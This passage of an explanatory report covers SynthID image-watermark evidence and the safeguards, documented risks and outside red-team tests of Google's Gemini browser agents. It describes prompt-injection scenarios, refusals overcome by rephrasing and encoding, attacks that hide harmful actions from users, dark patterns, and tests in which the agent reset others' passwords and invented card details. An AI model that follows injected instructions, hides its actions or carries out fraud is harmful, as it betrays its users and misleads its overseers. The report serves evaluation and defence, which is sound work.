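The same bug doesn't easily explain The Intercept's results. Gemini gave different answers for different files in January, then changed its answer about the same file, so starting a fresh chat is still a sensible precaution after the July fix. It also helps to ask specifically about SynthID and to save the prompt, the reply and the exact file. The portal is now a better choice for important cases because it reports the detector's result directly, not through a chatbot.

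### Comparing the result with other evidence

The confusion over SynthID did not undermine The Intercept's main claim, that somebody had changed the picture, because other evidence was enough to show it. *White House Doctored Photo With AI* traced the calm version to earlier posts by Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was at the arrest, said she had not been crying. When asked about the alteration, the White House pointed to a post that read, "The memes will continue." Only the claim that the picture was changed with Google's AI depended on the watermark.

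A SynthID mark can also be decisive evidence that an image is AI-generated. In July 2026 a picture that seemed to show Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, covered in tubes, spread on Reddit and X. The Next Web reported that the fact-checking website Snopes found a SynthID mark in the picture and identified it as AI-generated. Snopes didn't need to know whose AI had made it. The mark had survived screenshots on several platforms.

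Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) concluded later that month that the watermark was hard to break but didn't solve AI misinformation. The article appeared eleven months after Flash Image's release, so it is probably better evidence about the SynthID mark on newer images than about the 2025 model.

Other evidence is most important when a positive result seems wrong, as with the five politicians' images that Full Fact investigated. A denial from the person who posted an image isn't proof, because that person may not know that someone else edited it. The original camera file is more useful because it may record the camera model, date and settings, although people can edit these too. Other photographs of the same moment, taken by different people, are harder to fake.

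Visual flaws such as garbled text, odd hands or inconsistent shadows are a reason to investigate further. But Google's newer image models make fewer obvious mistakes, so an image without visible flaws may still be AI-generated.

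## The browser agent's safety controls and what Google documented

A browser agent may send an email or pay a bill before anyone checks what it is doing, whereas people can check a misleading image after it appears online. Google therefore built several safeguards for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, some inside the model and some outside it. Its October 2025 launch documents describe these safeguards but give no figures on how well they worked.

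### One booking, step by step

Google DeepMind's launch post includes a demo set in a pet spa. The agent had to find the pets living in California on a sign-up page, add them to the spa's customer database, and book a visit with a named specialist on 10 October, any time after 8 a.m. A task like this runs as a loop:

1. The developer's software sends the model the task, a screenshot and a history of recent actions.
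2. The model proposes an action, such as clicking the button for a new appointment. It may attach a request for user confirmation, a stop at which a person must approve the action.
3. A safety service outside the model assesses the proposal.
4. If the action needs confirmation, the developer's software asks the user.
5. The developer's software carries out the action in the browser.
6. The software sends back a new screenshot and the page's address, and the loop starts again.

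The loop ends when the agent finishes the task, an error occurs, or a safety response or the user stops it.

The model only proposes clicks, and the developer's software carries them out. The developer can therefore stop any action, but a confirmation request has no effect unless the developer's code passes it on to the user and waits for an answer. Google's terms forbade developers to bypass confirmation where it was required, though a careless developer could still break this legal obligation.

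| Safeguard in 2025 | When it acts | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Removing actions from the model's list | Before the task starts | Choose which actions to remove |
| Training to recognise high-stakes actions | While the model chooses an action | Write instructions on when to ask or refuse |
| Safety service | After each proposal, before execution | Act on its response |
| User confirmation | Before a high-stakes action | Show the request to a person and wait |
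| Blocking of dangerous sites | When the agent tries to reach one | Nothing, because Google's system does it |

The model card doesn't make clear which click in the spa demo should make the model stop for confirmation. It requires confirmation for payments, access to health or financial records, sending communications, and changing or managing files, but it also lists making appointments among the model's ordinary uses. A booking with a deposit clearly needs confirmation, but a free one may not, even if it takes the specialist's last open slot. A developer who wanted a stop before every booking could add that to the system instructions, which the model receives along with the user's task.

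### The risks in the model card

Google DeepMind's model card groups the risks into three categories. The first is intentional adversarial misuse, which includes prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in content the agent reads to divert it from its user's task. In the spa example, a pet owner could use the "special requests" box to tell the agent to email the customer list to an outside address. The agent would see that text in the same screenshot as the details it was supposed to copy.

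The second category is mistakes in ordinary use. The agent might misread a page, click the wrong button or fill in the wrong form, and some of these actions can't be undone. The third is releasing harmful or sensitive content, such as hateful text or someone's personal information.

The launch post divides the risks differently, into misuse by users, unexpected model behaviour, and prompt injections and scams on the web, and refers readers to the card for "these three key risks". This division is more useful because it separates malicious users from malicious websites. Asking the user to confirm an action may protect an honest user from a website's trick, but a user who wants to commit fraud will approve the action.

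To reduce these risks, Google DeepMind trained the model to recognise high-stakes actions such as purchases, downloads and messages, and to ask for confirmation first when a developer instructed it to. A monitoring system checked the model's proposed actions. It was meant to stop actions that Google's policies prohibit, require confirmation for high-stakes ones and block sites known for illegal or dangerous content. Gemini's content filters screened for harmful output.

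The details above describe what the safeguards were designed to do. The card mentions automated and human evaluations, test attacks by specialist teams, and checks by evaluators independent of the developers. It states that results for some of the internal safety evaluations "are listed below", but the section that follows lists only risks and safeguards, with no results. The companion document on test methods covers only the capability benchmarks.

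The most important missing numbers are the success rate of prompt injections and the share of high-stakes actions for which the agent requested confirmation. Even if the agent asked for confirmation before 98% of purchases, it would have about a one-in-three chance of making at least one of 20 purchases without asking (1 − 0.98^20), assuming its errors were independent. The rate of unnecessary requests also matters, because people who see constant requests tend to approve them without reading.

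For Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, Google DeepMind relied on the ethics and safety evaluations it had reported for the base model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. That's a reasonable starting point, because the two models share an architecture and most of their training. But Google then trained the new model to control interfaces, which could have changed how it responds to instructions on a screen. Its errors also have different consequences from a chatbot's, because a browser agent that misreads a web page may pay the wrong person instead of just giving a wrong answer.

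### Google's own research on prompt injection

In May 2025, five months before the Computer Use launch, Google published the white paper *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, which tested whether malicious instructions in retrieved data could make Gemini misuse the user's data or permissions. The tests used email and calendar tools.

Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), a summary of the white paper, explains how the company made Gemini more resistant to prompt injection. An automated system attacked the model repeatedly, and Google DeepMind then trained Gemini on the injections that worked, teaching it to ignore the planted instruction and carry out the user's original request. The company reported that this lowered the success rate of attacks without significantly affecting performance on normal tasks.

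Several defences that did well against fixed attacks did much worse against adaptive ones, in which the attacker studies the defence and keeps changing the injection until something works. Google DeepMind warned that testing only against fixed attacks gives "a false sense of security", and added that no model is completely immune.

The white paper is also a weak guide to Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The only 2.5 version named in it is an April preview of Flash, whereas the browser agent was built on Pro. An email assistant also reads mostly text, while a browser agent works from screenshots of pages that may contain adverts, pop-ups and comments from strangers. The May research shows that Google understood the problem and had a method that helped, but Google didn't report in the October card whether the method worked in a browser.

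### Tests by outsiders

hCaptcha's *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025) reports a test of a product it calls "Gemini Computer Use". It doesn't give a version, but the test took place in October 2025, so this was very probably the 2.5 model. The testers prepared 20 common kinds of abuse, such as trying out lists of credit card numbers, and asked each agent to carry them out. If an agent refused, they rephrased the request and then, if necessary, tried simple tricks such as encoding it.

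The agent completed 14 of the 16 cases that applied to Gemini and in the end refused none. It reset another user's password, made up an expiry date and security code for a credit card, and tried discount codes from WELCOME01 to WELCOME20. When it failed to hijack a login session by inserting a cookie, it said that the tool didn't support this.

hCaptcha lists 14 completed cases and three that failed because of a missing feature, a total of 17, although the test had only 16 cases. The company also sells bot-detection software, so it benefits when browser agents look dangerous. In *Browser Agents Are Racing Ahead. Their Safety Isn't*, an account of the same test, hCaptcha manager Wolffarth (2025) concluded that vendors had "put no meaningful safeguards in place". That is too strong for Gemini, because in five cases the testers needed a second attempt to overcome a refusal. Still, the agent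 reset other people's passwords, which is hard to reconcile with the card's description of a system that stops prohibited actions.

This test covered misuse by users and gives no success rate for prompt injection. The best public evidence on injection concerns the base model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply to the user.

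Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst of the 13 models. Attacks on it succeeded in 8.5% of attempts overall and in 16.2% of attempts in the computer-use scenarios, where the agents worked from screenshots. The average across models in those scenarios was 3.13%. The 8.5% figure excludes most attacks that worked but left a visible trace. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of all attempts and hid it in roughly half of those.

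Attacks were easier in the competition than they usually are in practice. Attackers could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, and the organisers had asked vendors to switch off their extra filters. Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks with a single exchange. Google's safety service and confirmations might have stopped many of these attacks, and the training for Computer Use might have made the model more or less vulnerable. Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, and an Anthropic model came first, but participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

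In May, Google had called Gemini 2.5 its most secure model family. Google was comparing the family with its own earlier models, so the claim can be true despite the last-place finish in the competition.

A website can mislead an agent without hidden instructions. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested dark patterns in *DECEPTICON*. These are designs that push visitors towards choices they didn't intend, such as preselected expensive delivery. On 600 generated tasks, they steered Gemini 2.5 Pro to the website's preferred outcome 75.6% of the time, compared with 31% for people. The model completed every task on versions of the same pages without dark patterns, so the designs caused the failures.

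This matters for the card's second category, mistakes in ordinary use. The test again used the base model, with different software around it and no confirmation step. A person asked to approve the final purchase might notice the delivery charge, but the people in the study fell for nearly a third of the tricks, so a quick look before clicking "approve" won't catch every trick.

### Why Google left the model out of its Frontier Safety Framework

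The Frontier Safety Framework is Google DeepMind's policy for testing models for capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping with a major cyberattack. Google DeepMind did not assess Gemini 2.5 Computer Use under this framework. According to the model card, the model was "not in scope" because developers could use it only through the computer use tool, which limited its capabilities to controlling browsers and mobile interfaces.

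There is a decent case for the decision. Google had already assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the Gemini 2.5 technical report stated that it had not reached any of the framework's critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm. Extra training in operating a browser probably doesn't teach a model much about biology or writing malicious code, so repeating every test for each specialised version would take a lot of work and provide little information.

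But the card makes a different argument, which is weak. Restricting a model's interface doesn't show what the model can do through it. A browser gives access to email, bank accounts, cloud servers and programming tools, and an agent that can type into a web page can type code into a server's online console. The launch post itself presents working "behind logins" as a crucial step for agents.

The omission matters most for cybersecurity. Although 2.5 Pro reached no critical level, its cybersecurity results had passed an early-warning threshold, according to the same technical report. Better browser control might add to these capabilities, for example by letting a model carry out steps that it could previously only describe. The 2.5 Computer Use model often failed ordinary web tasks, so it was probably not a severe danger. A short test of whether the new training had changed the cybersecurity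 results would have supported that conclusion better than a statement about scope.

### The image model's card

Gemini 2.5 Flash Image shares a model card with the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Computer Use got its own card on launch day. Readers of the shared card need to check which model each safety result applies to, because results for written answers are weak evidence about the images a model will make. Google lists the shared card as updated on 26 September 2025, a month after the image model's preview, but this revision date doesn't show that Google first published the card late.

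### What Google added for later models

Google documented more safeguards after it built computer use into its general models. Quiros announced in June 2026 that Gemini 3.5 Flash had received adversarial training specifically for computer use, to reduce the risk of prompt injection. Google also released two optional safeguards for businesses. One requires user confirmation for sensitive or irreversible actions, and the other stops a task when it detects an injection. The announcement includes no success rates for the training or either safeguard.

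Google's current developer documentation, *Computer use*, covers Gemini 3 and 4 models and is much more detailed than the 2025 card. The safety system can allow a proposed action, require confirmation or block it. Seven policy categories, including financial transactions, creating accounts and accepting legal terms, help determine when a person has to approve an action. Developers can turn off some of these policies.

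The injection detector checks screenshots for hidden instructions and blocks the action if it finds any. It is off by default, so a business that doesn't read this part of the documentation will run its agent without the detector.

Confirmation also depends on the developer's code. Google's sample confirmation function prints an explanation of the risk and then returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for a reply. It's obviously a placeholder, with a comment telling the developer to ask the user. But if a developer copied it unchanged, the agent would approve every action flagged for confirmation.

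The same documentation recommends running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do, and restricting it to a list of approved websites. These measures work even when the model has been fooled. If the spa's agent can reach only the sign-up page and the customer database, it cannot carry out an injected order to email the customer list.

Some evidence suggests that newer Gemini models resist injections better. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model, and 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% against Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is slightly biased against Gemini 2.5 Pro because the organisers had picked some of the attacks for having succeeded against it. But they took at most nine such attacks from each of 41 scenarios, so these could account for at most 14 of the 45 percentage points.

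*Invisible Ink Threats* (August 2026) tested seven models as computer-use agents and reported much worse results for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When the user's instructions were loosely worded, 90.5% of attacks against it succeeded, the highest rate of the seven. The lowest was 51.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The attacks misused the agent's normal abilities and avoided openly destructive commands, which makes them harder to recognise. More specific instructions from the user reduced the risk but did not remove it. The 90.5% can't be compared with the 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the attacks and rules were different, and it may not reflect an agent with Google's optional detector switched on. But Google had already given Gemini 3.5 Flash its targeted training against prompt injection, so that training alone was not enough to stop these attacks.
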